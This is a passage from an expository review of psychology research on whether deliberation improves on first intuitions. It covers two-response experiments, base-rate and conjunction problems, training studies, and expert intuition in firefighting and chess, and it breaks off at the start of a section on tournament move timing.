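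The drift diffusion model assumes that a person's current leaning does not affect how they read the next piece of evidence. Forst and Glöckner favor a different single-process model, a network in which the evidence and the person's leaning influence each other. Their participants chose between two stocks in 60 problems, using recommendations from four experts whose past accuracy was shown. In one problem, an expert who had been right 87% of the time favored stock A, two who had been right 76% and 60% of the time favored stock B, and the fourth favored both. B has more votes, but if the experts err independently, the first expert's recommendation gives odds of about 6.7 to 1 for A (0.87 to 0.13), while the other two together give odds of only about 4.8 to 1 for B, so A is the better choice.

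In the network, each expert and each stock is a node. Experts strengthen the stocks they recommend and weaken the others, and the two stocks weaken each other. A stock that pulls ahead also strengthens the experts who favor it. Forst and Glöckner point to earlier findings that people re-evaluate the evidence in this way while still deciding. If so, an early leaning can affect how people evaluate whatever comes after it, which makes thinking for longer different from looking at more dots.

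Deliberation still helped in their experiment. Participants told to take their time and reflect spent 9.2 seconds per choice and made the better choice 91% of the time. Those told to decide quickly and intuitively spent 5.6 seconds and made the better choice 87% of the time. A four-point gain is modest for about two thirds more time, but the intuitive group was already at 87% and had little room to improve.

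The network model fit most participants best, and the mix of strategies did not differ reliably between the groups. A higher bound could also explain why the deliberate group was slower and more accurate. Forst and Glöckner doubt this explanation, partly because the deliberate group was no more confident. But they did not fit a drift diffusion model to their data, so the experiment doesn't rule it out.

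### Options nobody has thought of yet

Both models describe a choice between options that are available from the start. The drift diffusion model allows only two options. Hu and colleagues mention related models in which any number of options can race one another to a bound, but those options must also be available from the start.

Much everyday deliberation consists of finding new options. Someone choosing between two job offers may realize after a week that she could ask her current employer for shorter hours, and a chess player may find a move he did not consider at first. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person who has not thought of "5 cents" has no bound for that answer, and weighing "10 cents" for longer will not create one.

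The models also leave out new arguments. In the drift diffusion model, each glimpse shifts the accumulated evidence a little, and no single glimpse decides the answer. But a person who checks "10 cents" and sees that the prices add up to too much has a decisive reason to reject that answer, however strongly the earlier evidence seemed to favor it.

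## Correcting a first answer: experiments that ask twice

On the classic account, people who solve the bat-and-ball problem normally think of "10 cents" first and then correct it by deliberating. An experiment that records only final answers can't test this, because someone who corrected "10 cents" and someone who thought of "5 cents" at once both answer "5 cents". Response times don't help much either, since someone who answers slowly may have calculated from the start without ever considering 10 cents. Researchers therefore ask people for two answers to the same problem, a design known as the two-response paradigm.

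### The procedure

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, ran four versions of such an experiment with 419 people in total. Each person solved eight base-rate problems and eight syllogisms, and half of each set were conflict problems. In one type of base-rate problem, participants first read the names of two groups, such as clowns and accountants. Two seconds later they read that "Person L" is funny, and after two more seconds they read that the sample contains 5 clowns and 995 accountants. They then choose the group L more likely belongs to. This is a conflict problem because the stereotype suggests a clown but the numbers favor an accountant.

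Participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then saw the same problem again and could think as long as they liked before giving a final answer and another confidence rating. One version relied on these instructions alone. Another added a 3-second deadline for the first answer, a third made people remember a pattern of four dots while giving that answer, and the strictest version combined the deadline with the dots. The researchers chose 3 seconds because another group, asked only to read the problems and click a random answer, took almost that long. They discarded trials on which people missed the deadline or misremembered the dots.

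Each answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible patterns. Suppose that 100 trials divide as follows:

| First answer | Final answer | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 25 |

Deliberation raises accuracy from 30% to 35%, a net gain of 5 percentage points. The non-correction rate, which is the share of right final answers that were already right at first, is 25 out of 35, or about 71%. If people could get a conflict problem right only by correcting a wrong intuition, the rate would be 0%.

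The non-correction rate ignores the 60 trials on which people were wrong both times, so it can be high even when most people lack good intuitions. It is also a poor measure of how useful deliberation is. In this example, people corrected 10 of their 70 wrong first answers and abandoned 5 of their 30 right ones.

### How often the first answer is right

In Bago and De Neys's experiments, most people who ended up with the right answer to a conflict problem had given it straight away. This share, called the non-correction rate, was 75% for base-rate problems and 88% for syllogisms, which is hard to reconcile with the classic account. Other results fit that account well. People were wrong both times on about half of the trials, and they sometimes corrected a wrong first answer, though only about 15% of the time on base-rate problems and 11% on syllogisms.

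*The Smart System 1* (2019) reports seven studies that cast doubt on the corrective view for the bat-and-ball problem itself. In these studies too, more of the right final answers had been right from the start than had been corrected from a wrong first answer. Some researchers remain unconvinced that most right answers to this problem are intuitive.

Voudouri, Białek and De Neys (2024) applied the method to gambles in *Fast & slow decisions under risk*. For example, a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $10 has an expected value of $1, but most people would rather not take it. Participants usually chose the safe option at both stages. When they chose by expected value after deliberating, they had usually made the same choice at first. Refusing such a gamble isn't clearly a mistake, so this result is better evidence about how people arrive at these choices than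 about whether deliberation improves them.

The results are rather different for trivia questions that contain a false detail. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the story is about Noah. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 people ten such questions, mixed with ten unaltered ones. Participants could choose the tempting answer, another wrong answer, "don't know" or a statement that the question can't be answered in this form. They had 5 seconds to give their first answer while remembering four crosses in a 3 × 3 grid. In a second experiment, another 100 people had 4 seconds and had to remember five dots in a 4 × 4 grid.

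Researchers have also used the method with the Stroop task, in which people see a color word, such as "red" printed in blue, and have to identify the color of the letters. Participants had three quarters of a second for the first answer and had to remember six digits. The table gives the percentage of trials with each pattern, counting only conflict problems, altered questions and mismatched color words.

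| Task | Wrong–wrong | Wrong–right | Right–wrong | Right–right | Net gain (points) | Non-correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 56.7 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 30.0 | 6.9 | 75% |
| Syllogisms | 48.1 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 42.3 | 2.4 | 88% |
| Altered trivia, 5 seconds | 62.9 | 16.7 | 1.2 | 19.2 | 15.5 | 46% |
| Altered trivia, 4 seconds | 64.2 | 22.5 | 1.4 | 11.9 | 21.1 | 28% |
| Stroop | 5.5 | 27.2 | 1.9 | 65.4 | 25.3 | 71% |

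(For the trivia questions, the non-correction rate is an average of individual participants' rates, so it differs somewhat from the rate that the patterns in the table would give.)

The non-correction rate, the share of correct final answers that were already correct at first, is about the same for base-rate problems and the Stroop task. But the second answer improved accuracy by 7 points in the base-rate problems and 25 in the Stroop task, because people corrected few of their wrong first answers in the former and most of them in the latter. The Stroop gain is hard to credit to reflection, since people took only about a second to give the final answer, and some of them may just have needed that time to find the right key.

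The Stroop figures also depend heavily on which trials the researchers count. People missed the deadline on 36% of the trials with mismatched words. When the researchers added those trials back and counted every missing first answer as wrong, the non-correction rate fell from 71% to 47%. Even under this deliberately harsh assumption, nearly half of the right final answers had been right at first.

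### When the second answer is worse

In all of these tasks, people were right more often the second time, by a little or a lot, but a second answer is not always more accurate. In *Rise and fall of conflicting intuitions during reasoning*, Bago and De Neys (2017) changed the order of the information in base-rate problems. When people read the stereotype before the group sizes, accuracy rose from 29.7% on the first answer to 41.6% on the final one. When the order was reversed, accuracy fell from 31.8% to 24.3%, because people switched from right to wrong on 12.1% of trials and from wrong to right on only 4.6%.

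The researchers had expected the information people read last to have the stronger influence on both answers, but it did so only on the final one. Their explanation, a guess made after seeing the results, is that an intuition grows, peaks and then fades, so the stronger intuition after three seconds may be the weaker one a little later. They also took the data for one of the two orders from another of their studies, which makes the comparison between the groups less reliable. The fall from 31.8% to 24.3% doesn't depend on that comparison, because it happened within one group of people who solved the same problems twice.

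### Doubts about the first answers

People may still be able to deliberate a little within three seconds while memorizing a pattern of dots. Bago and De Neys reply that if right first answers depended on deliberation, they should become rarer as the conditions get stricter. Instead, the share of trials in which both the first and final answers were right rose from 27% with instructions alone to 33% with both deadline and load for base-rate problems, and from 35% to 50% for syllogisms.

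In the strictest version, people had to remember the dots while giving both their first and final answers. They did at least as well on the final answer as people who had no dots to remember. Either deliberation contributed little to the final answers or remembering the dots did little to prevent deliberation, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

The trivia experiments are more informative here because the harder conditions did lower the accuracy of first answers. First answers to the altered questions were right 20.4% of the time under the easier conditions and 13.3% under the harder ones, while final accuracy barely changed (35.9% and 34.4%). Some of the right first answers under the easier conditions therefore probably needed a little deliberation, or at least enough time to read the question properly, but people still gave some right first answers under the harder conditions.

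Guessing could also produce correct first answers, since a person who picks at random between two options is right half the time. Bago and De Neys point out that people did much better on control problems, where the stereotype and the group sizes favor the same answer, than on conflict problems. If everyone had been guessing, they would have done about equally well on both. Some people may still have guessed some of the time.

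The control problems also give a rough estimate of how often people guessed. First answers to them were wrong about 7% of the time for base rates and 23% for syllogisms. If all of these mistakes were unlucky guesses, there would be about as many lucky ones. If people also guessed equally often on conflict problems, they would get 7% of the base-rate problems and 23% of the syllogisms right by luck. Their first answers were in fact right 33% and 46% of the time. On these assumptions, luck could explain about a fifth of the right first answers to base-rate problems and half of those to syllogisms. The true shares are probably smaller, since people make mistakes for other reasons too. Still, the 88% non-correction rate for syllogisms looks less impressive than the 75% for base rates.

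Bago and De Neys also argue that people were too consistent to be guessing. For each person, they calculated how often the most common of the four patterns occurred across that person's conflict problems. The average was 85% for base-rate problems and 74% for syllogisms. Someone who tossed a coin to answer each of four problems, then kept the same answer when asked again, would average 69%, so this is good evidence against guessing on the base-rate problems but weak evidence on the syllogisms.

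The trivia experiments offered four options, so a random guesser would be right both times on only about 6% of trials. Participants were right both times on 19% and 12% of trials. People who got the first answer wrong also chose the tempting answer far more often than the other two wrong options.

The first answer may also anchor the second. People may want to seem consistent, or not bother to reconsider a question they have just answered. Either would reduce the number of corrections and make deliberation look less useful than it is. Beucler and colleagues tested this by having 50 people answer the trivia questions only once, with no deadline or load. They were right 63.9% of the time across altered and unaltered questions, almost the same as the 64.9% for final answers in the two-response experiment.

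In another experiment, Beucler and colleagues gave 200 people one block of questions to answer quickly and a block of different questions to think about. With the usual false details, people got 13.5% of the altered questions right in the quick block and 30.1% in the slow one. That gain of about 17 points is close to the gains in the experiments that asked each question twice, so anchoring seems to have had little effect on these questions.

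### What a correct intuition amounts to

People can get the first answer right without any grasp of logic or probability. In the problem about the clowns and accountants, anyone who picks the group with the larger number will be right. The same shortcut would fail if Person L were pregnant and the groups were 995 men and 5 women. Bago and De Neys used milder descriptions, such as "funny" and "strong", so that the larger group would always be the better answer. This makes the problems fair, but it also means that a right answer doesn't show whether someone weighed both the description and the group sizes or just followed the bigger number.

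Bago and De Neys compare a logical intuition to recognizing a name from a list that one couldn't have recited. They don't claim that people quickly carry out the full reasoning. A person may sense that "clown" is a questionable answer but would probably need to deliberate to explain why. They also mention experiments in which participants rated how much they liked a conclusion or how bright it looked. People gave higher ratings to conclusions that followed logically from the premises, even though nobody had asked them about logic. One explanation is that valid conclusions are easier to process and that people mistake this ease for liking or brightness.

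So intuition may respond to a cue that usually accompanies validity rather than to validity itself. This doesn't affect an answer's accuracy as long as the cue is reliable, but it matters when someone meets an unfamiliar problem in which the cue is missing or misleading.

At least some correct intuitions are learned. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) found that short training favored logical intuitions over stereotypical ones. In *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 100 bat-and-ball problems. Those who learned to solve them were as likely to do so by immediate insight as by deliberation.

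### What makes people think again

If the right answer can come to mind as quickly as the wrong one, the two can compete before any deliberation begins. Researchers look for signs of this competition by comparing conflict problems with control problems. If people are slower or less confident on the conflict problems, researchers call this conflict detection.

Bago and De Neys found that people were slightly less confident in their first answer on base-rate conflict problems than on control problems, even when they kept that answer. Confidence was 6 points lower when both answers were wrong, 7 points lower when both were right, and 21 points lower when people changed from a right answer to a wrong one. People who changed their answer, in either direction, were less confident at first and then took longer over the final answer. This fits De Neys's proposal that a near tie between two intuitions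 triggers deliberation.

The drop in confidence doesn't mean that people know they are wrong. In the first trivia experiment, people who missed the false detail in a question were still 72% confident on average, compared with 90% when they answered an unaltered question correctly. They had slight doubts but were far from suspecting that the question was faulty.

These comparisons don't show what causes what. A person who is unsure for some other reason, such as tiredness, might both report low confidence and think for longer. Experiments that change the amount of conflict are more convincing. *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* describes two experiments that varied the group sizes and whether these agreed with the stereotype. Participants were slower and less confident when the two conflicted, whichever answer they gave.

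*Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* goes further, with an experiment on 263 people in which some descriptions suggested one group and others suggested both. The researchers also varied which of these suggestions the group sizes supported. When more intuitions were in conflict, participants took longer, were less confident and gave more weight to the group sizes in their probability estimates. De Neys's proposal predicts all three changes. But close choices take longer anyway, so the longer times alone don't show that a separate, deliberate process took over. The greater weight on the group sizes is also ambiguous. A description that suggests both groups is weaker evidence for either one, so people should rely more on the group sizes even if they think no harder.

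Beucler and colleagues tried to strengthen the correct intuition, with mixed results. They made the false detail easier to spot, for example by replacing Moses with Goliath. People then got 28.9% of the altered questions right in the quick block, up from 13.5%. But those who still fell for the false detail were about as confident as before (73%, compared with 74%). If the correct intuition had become stronger for them too, they should have been less confident in the wrong answer. Perhaps the change helped some people a lot and others not at all.

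Deliberation probably has triggers other than conflict. In *Deliberation is (probably) triggered and sustained by multiple mechanisms*, Pennycook (2023) argues that people sometimes deliberate when they feel little uncertainty, and may choose not to when a problem looks too complicated. People also differ in how much they like to think things through. Those who are more willing to question their own views more often answer base-rate problems according to the group sizes.

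### Overriding the first answer or defending it

Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) describe three stages of reasoning in *What makes us think?*. First, a problem brings one or more intuitive answers to mind, some faster than others. Second, the mind looks for conflict between these answers. If there is no conflict, or the person misses it, they accept the fastest answer with only a brief check. If they detect a conflict, they move to a third stage of more serious deliberation, which can take two forms.

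Pennycook and colleagues call one form of deliberation decoupling. The person holds back the fastest answer and replaces it with another that came to mind, or combines several into a new one. Someone who first thinks "clown" may set that aside and answer "accountant" because of the numbers. The other form is rationalization, in which the person looks for support for the fastest answer and never seriously considers the alternative. The same participant might reason that accountants are rarely funny and become more certain that L is a clown.

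According to the model, people can go wrong either by failing to notice the conflict or by noticing it and then using the extra thought to defend the wrong answer. Pennycook and colleagues cite an experiment, using another kind of probability problem, in which 44% of participants showed no drop in confidence when they gave biased answers, which suggests that many had not noticed the conflict. They also describe a brain-imaging study of base-rate problems in which a region associated with detecting conflict was more active on conflict problems, whichever answer people gave. A region associated with holding back responses was more active when people based their answer on the group sizes.

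It is harder to show that people who noticed the conflict and kept the stereotypical answer were rationalizing. Pennycook and colleagues infer rationalization from the extra time these people took, but allow that some may have weighed the stereotype against the numbers and found the stereotype more convincing.

The two-response experiments offer little evidence that people spend long defending their first answers. In Bago and De Neys's data, people who kept a wrong answer gave it quickly and confidently the second time as well, so most of them probably gave it little further thought. But few people care whether a stranger is a clown, and they may put more effort into defending a first answer about something that matters to them, such as whether a political headline is true.

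## When more time does not help: missing knowledge of the right method

People can also keep a wrong answer because they don't know how to find the right one. This is obvious for long multiplication, but it may be true even of problems that seem to need only common sense, such as the Linda problem (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983).

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants rank several statements about her by how probable they are. One is that she is a bank teller, and another is that she is a bank teller and also an active feminist. Most people put the longer statement higher. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable:

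P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

If a woman like Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and 90% of the bank tellers like her are feminists, the chance that she is both is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. Ranking "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Some people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", and for them that ranking isn't a mistake.

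The standard explanation is that people judge how well Linda fits each description, which is easier than working out a probability. Extra time can help them notice that their ranking breaks the conjunction rule if they know the rule. Otherwise, they can only compare Linda with the descriptions more carefully, which makes "feminist bank teller" seem to fit even better.

### Testing who knows the rule

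Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, tested a general version of this idea, the rule-access hypothesis, which holds that deliberation can apply only rules that a person knows and recognizes as relevant. They quote Kahneman, who argued in 2000 that a task is too difficult when intuition favors a wrong answer and deliberation can't supply the right rule, either because the person doesn't know it or because nothing in the problem brings it to mind.

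On this view, extra time helps only people who know the rule but need some effort to use it. It does not help people who lack the rule or experts who apply it at once. If 50% of a group lack the rule and 30% apply it at once, more time can raise the group's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

Lawson and colleagues tested 1,706 people online in two sessions at least a day apart. The first session tested whether people knew six statistical rules, using two easy questions for each. For the conjunction rule, one question asked people to rank three statements about a woman's car by likelihood: it has Bluetooth speakers, it is green, and it has both features. Nothing about the woman makes the combination seem especially likely, so people who rank it last probably have some grasp of the rule. In the second session, participants solved two harder problems for each rule, including the Linda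 problem. The researchers randomly assigned some people to answer with their first intuition, some to reflect deeply, and some to receive a $0.50 bonus if a randomly chosen answer was right. A control group gave their best answers.

| Comparison | Accuracy on the harder problems | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer quickly, compared with control | 52.2% and 58.9% | −6.7 |
| Told to reflect, compared with control | 61.6% and 58.9% | +2.7 |
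| Offered a bonus, compared with control | 60.6% and 58.9% | +1.7 |
| CRT score of 3, compared with 0 | 70.4% and 42.0% | +28.4 |
| Both questions on the relevant rule right, compared with neither (control group) | 68.5% and 26.5% | +42.0 |

Hurrying clearly did harm, but the benefit of reflecting was small and uncertain. The people told to reflect happened to know slightly more of the rules to begin with, and once the researchers accounted for this, reflecting had no statistically significant benefit.

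The 42-point gap overstates the value of knowing a particular rule, because people who know one rule tend to know others and to be good at such problems generally. Questions about the five rules that were irrelevant to the problem produced an average gap of 30.7 points. Still, knowing the relevant rule predicted success better than knowing a randomly chosen other rule in all 500 comparisons the researchers ran, even after they accounted for CRT scores and numerical skill.

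The hypothesis also predicts that the instruction to reflect should mainly help people who know the rule, but Lawson and colleagues found no sign of this. High CRT scorers did gain more from knowing the rule than low scorers. Hurrying also seemed to harm people who knew the rule more, but this was not statistically significant. The failed prediction is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because people told to reflect typically spent about 41 seconds on a problem, compared with 33 in the control group. The extra eight seconds helped so little overall that it would have been hard to detect who benefited.

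### Reminding people of what they know

People may also know a rule but need a prompt to use it. In *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, Obrecht and Chesney (2016) gave 438 students problems about people like Paul, a well-spoken man with a beautiful home in a wealthy suburb, who was drawn at random from a group of 997 nurses and 3 doctors. The students rated whether he was a doctor or a nurse from 1 (very confident he was a doctor) to 6 (very confident he was a nurse). Before answering, some students judged the strength of an argument for using the group sizes, an argument for using the description, or both.

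Students who had judged the argument about group sizes gave an average rating of 2.91, compared with 2.57 for those who hadn't. Some versions of the argument only repeated the numbers, while others also explained why they mattered, but the explanation made no significant difference to the ratings. This suggests that many students already understood that a randomly chosen person is more likely to come from the larger group. But the effect was modest, since the midpoint of the scale is 3.5 and the average student still leaned toward "doctor" even after judging the argument.

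The prompt worked mainly on students who were weaker with numbers. Their average rating rose from 2.15 with no argument to 2.85 with the argument about group sizes, while the average for stronger students barely changed (2.76 without the argument and 2.68 with it). Obrecht and Chesney suggest that the stronger students were more likely to recognize on their own that group sizes matter.

More surprisingly, judging the argument for the stereotype also moved ratings toward "nurse", from 2.61 to 2.86. Obrecht and Chesney take this as evidence that any prompt to deliberate helps. Another possible explanation is that judging the argument made students less sure of their answers in general. When the description and the group sizes agreed, the average confidence in the right answer fell from 4.79 to 4.59 among students who judged the stereotype argument. In both cases the ratings moved toward the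 middle of the scale. The researchers also didn't measure whether the students deliberated more.

### A month's income for a right answer

If people make these mistakes because they don't bother to think, a large enough reward should prevent many of them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two of another type for a possible bonus of $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than the typical student's monthly income.

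Students offered the larger bonus took about 40% longer to answer than the others, but they made significantly fewer mistakes on only one of six tasks, the CRT. On the other five, the researchers could rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 points, depending on the task, so a modest benefit remains possible on some. Even with a month's income at stake, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong. A group of 68 researchers and Harvard students had predicted that raising the bonus from small to large would improve performance by an average of 25%.

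One of the problems shows why effort alone may not help. Among women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. The task is to find the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do about 95 of the 990 without it, so the chance is 8 out of 103, or about 8%. A person who doesn't know that they need to compare these two groups can think about the 80% for a long time without getting any closer to the answer. Only 11% of answers to problems like this were approximately right when the numbers were percentages, compared with 26% when the problem gave a diagram and counts of women, which complete part of the calculation.

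The wording of the Wason selection task, the puzzle with four cards, made an even larger difference. With abstract cards showing numbers and colors, 14% of answers were right. Another version had the same logic but asked the students whom to check in a bar with a drinking age of 18. They could choose among a beer drinker, a soda drinker, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old, and 57% correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The familiar setting raised accuracy by 43 points, while the larger bonus had no statistically significant effect on either version. This fits Kahneman's point that people may have a suitable rule but fail to use it because nothing brings it to mind.

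CRT scores probably improved because most students could already do the arithmetic and some only needed a reason to check their answers. Lawson and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the study, say that accuracy rose from about 35% in the control condition to 48% with the very large bonus.

### Fifty attempts, and being told the answer

Repeating a problem gives people more time with it and more chances to notice what is wrong. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, had 62 people attempt 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in about an hour, without feedback. For example, if a building has 340 dogs and cats, and there are 300 more dogs than cats, how many cats are there? The answer is 20, but 40 is tempting. People gave a quick answer to each problem and then a considered one.

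Most participants (61%) got both their quick and considered answers wrong on most problems throughout. Another 23% gave the right considered answer to the first problem, though some may have known the original puzzle. Only 16% started out wrong and then worked out the solution, always before the twentieth problem. Boredom is unlikely to explain the failures, because participants' quick answers were 97% correct on similar problems without the "more than" wording.

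Most people never found the right method, even with extra time. Those who did needed to deliberate mainly while finding it. Once they had given one or two correct answers after deliberating, they usually got the next problems right with their quick answers too.

Not everyone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong lacks the necessary arithmetic. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, most of them on this problem. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, nearly half of the online participants kept the answer "10 cents" even after a hint that it was wrong. Meyer and Frederick call people "careless" if they switch to the right answer after such a hint and "hopeless" if they don't. Another version of the question gave the answer, $5, and asked people to type the number 5. The forum post *A Bat and Ball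 made me Sad* notes that 23% still got it wrong.

Missing knowledge can't explain that last result. Some of these people probably weren't reading carefully, and others may have suspected a trick. Meyer and Frederick also found that people hold on to an intuition even when simple arithmetic contradicts it, especially if it is approximately right. Someone who pictures a $1 bat and a 10-cent ball gets the correct total and a difference of 90 cents, which may seem close enough to a dollar. So the rule-access hypothesis is at best part of the explanation for errors on this problem, because people also have to apply the rule strictly and believe the result.

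### Teaching the rule

People who know a rule differ in many other ways from people who don't, so the best test is to teach the rule to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Boissin and colleagues did this for the conjunction fallacy with 100 people. The trained group solved three problems and read a short explanation after each. For instance, they read that cashiers who are also computer hackers are a subgroup of all cashiers, so a person is more likely to be a cashier than to be both. The control group solved the same problems without the explanations. Before and after these three problems, both groups answered test problems, first quickly and then after deliberating.

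Before the training, time to think didn't help. In the group about to receive the explanations, 16% of quick answers avoided the fallacy, but only 5% of considered answers did. Participants seem to have carefully applied a faulty method. But part of the drop may be due to careless clicking in the quick answers, since two of the four options counted as correct and a careless click had a 50% chance of being right. After the training, 60% of quick answers and 63% of considered ones were right. The control group's accuracy rose by only 3 to 4 points.

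In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 147 French speakers, using conjunction, base-rate and bat-and-ball problems. The table shows average accuracy across all three types.

| Group | Quick answers, before | Considered answers, before | Quick answers, after | Considered answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 37.8% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 84.2% |
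| Untrained | 32.8% | 42.8% | 39.2% | 44.2% |

Before the training, unlimited time raised the trained group's scores by about 14 points. The explanations raised their scores on quick answers by 45 points, and after that, unlimited time added only 1.4 points. Trained people did far better in a few seconds than untrained people did with unlimited time. They also still did well on control problems, where the first thought is right, so they hadn't simply learned to reject whatever came to mind first.

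Such training probably helps more than asking people to think harder, because it teaches them the rule and reminds them to use it. But the test problems closely resembled the training problems, which makes the gains look more general than they are. Boissin and colleagues found that training on conjunction problems did not improve performance on base-rate problems, or vice versa.

The effect of the training also faded, more for conjunction problems than for base-rate problems. Considered answers to conjunction problems were right 5% of the time before the training, 63% just after it, and 34% two months later. For base-rate problems, the figures were 53%, 87%, and 81%.

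A few minutes of instruction can therefore help much more than extra time, if a teacher knows in advance which rule people will need. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem has no such teacher, so more time helps mainly if they can find the method themselves, as 10 of Raoelison and De Neys's 62 participants did.

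## Recognizing a familiar pattern: experts and first impressions

After enough practice, some people solve bat-and-ball problems at a glance. Experts can do something similar with much harder problems in their own field. Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, defined intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind stored information that provides the answer. By one estimate, a chess master recognizes 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, so a good move can occur to him before he has calculated anything.

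Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how fire commanders came up with a plan through recognition and tested it with brief deliberation. Most commanders thought of only one plan, although Klein's team had expected them to choose between two. They imagined carrying the plan out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and if they couldn't fix it, they moved on to the next plan that came to mind.

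Experts often can't say what they have recognized. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. By questioning them about particular cases, researchers identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So an expert's inability to explain a judgment is only weak evidence that the judgment is wrong.

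### When to trust an expert's first answer

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein much of his studying its successes, so they expected to disagree. They settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

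Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning, and a commander soon learns whether he read the signs correctly. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. In a 15-year study, highly educated and experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. If they are right, longer deliberation can't improve these forecasts either, because the available cues carry no information about the outcome.

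The evidence about firefighters is weaker, though. Researchers checked the forecasts against what happened, but they usually identify expert firefighters by their reputation among colleagues and a record of successful outcomes. A commander whose plan worked rarely finds out whether a different plan would have saved more of the building.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. He got plenty of feedback, and it always seemed to confirm his skill.

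Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has met the two conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Skill may also fail to carry over between closely related tasks. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are too cheap. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to ask how predictable the environment is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

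### First and final moves in chess

Chess meets both conditions, and programs that play far better than any human can score each decision. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 63 strong players 56 positions for five seconds each and asked who was ahead and by how much. They then compared the answers with a chess program's evaluations. Differences in the players' official skill ratings accounted for 44% of the variation in error, even though nobody had time for much calculation. Players made larger errors on positions with about 25 pieces than on those with about 16, which suggests that even experts take in a position part by part.

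That experiment didn't measure what players gain from thinking longer. Moxley and colleagues (2012) let players think about each position for up to five minutes and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. According to Chassy and colleagues, better players already proposed better first moves, but in complex positions players at all levels tended to improve on their first idea. Chassy and colleagues object that the first move mentioned is not a pure intuition, because players typically study a position for a couple of minutes before proposing a move. If so, the experiment may underestimate the total benefit of thinking, because players had already gained some of it before they mentioned their first move.

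Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, gave 34 chess players 15 seconds to choose a move in each of four positions. The players then had 45 seconds to list other candidate moves and four more minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, with help from a chess program, scored the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move). The masters' first and final moves were both better than those of players just below their level. The extra time improved the weaker players' choices but not the masters'. In an older study, masters played about as well with 5 seconds per move as with 120, while weaker club players did worse when hurried.

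With only ten masters and four positions, Medvegy and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit. Other evidence suggests that strong players do gain from more time. The website Silicon Canals describes a study of about 200 million online moves in which extra time improved play, sometimes more for masters than for less experienced players. It also mentions a 2026 study of 20 grandmasters in which severe time pressure led to more blunders.

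*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) followed up the 2022 experiment with weaker players, giving the same four positions to 92 people online. In the original study, the first move a player thought of was usually better than the second, and the second better than the third. Among the weaker players, the first move had no statistically significant advantage over later ones, and they settled on their first move only 37% of the time. Trusting the first idea seems to be a good rule only for people who have learned enough patterns.

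Raab and colleagues also conclude that these players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones, but the averages they report seem inconsistent with this. Moves chosen in 15 seconds averaged 2.32 out of 5, and moves chosen without time pressure averaged 2.93. The gain was larger in tactical positions (2.22 to 3.11), where a player must find a concrete sequence of moves, than in strategic positions (2.41 to 2.75), which call for a long-term plan.

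### Why quick moves are often better

In real chess games, players choose how long to think about each move. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analyzed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players of grandmaster strength. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart, and checked whether each remaining move matched the one that the chess program Stockfish ranked first.

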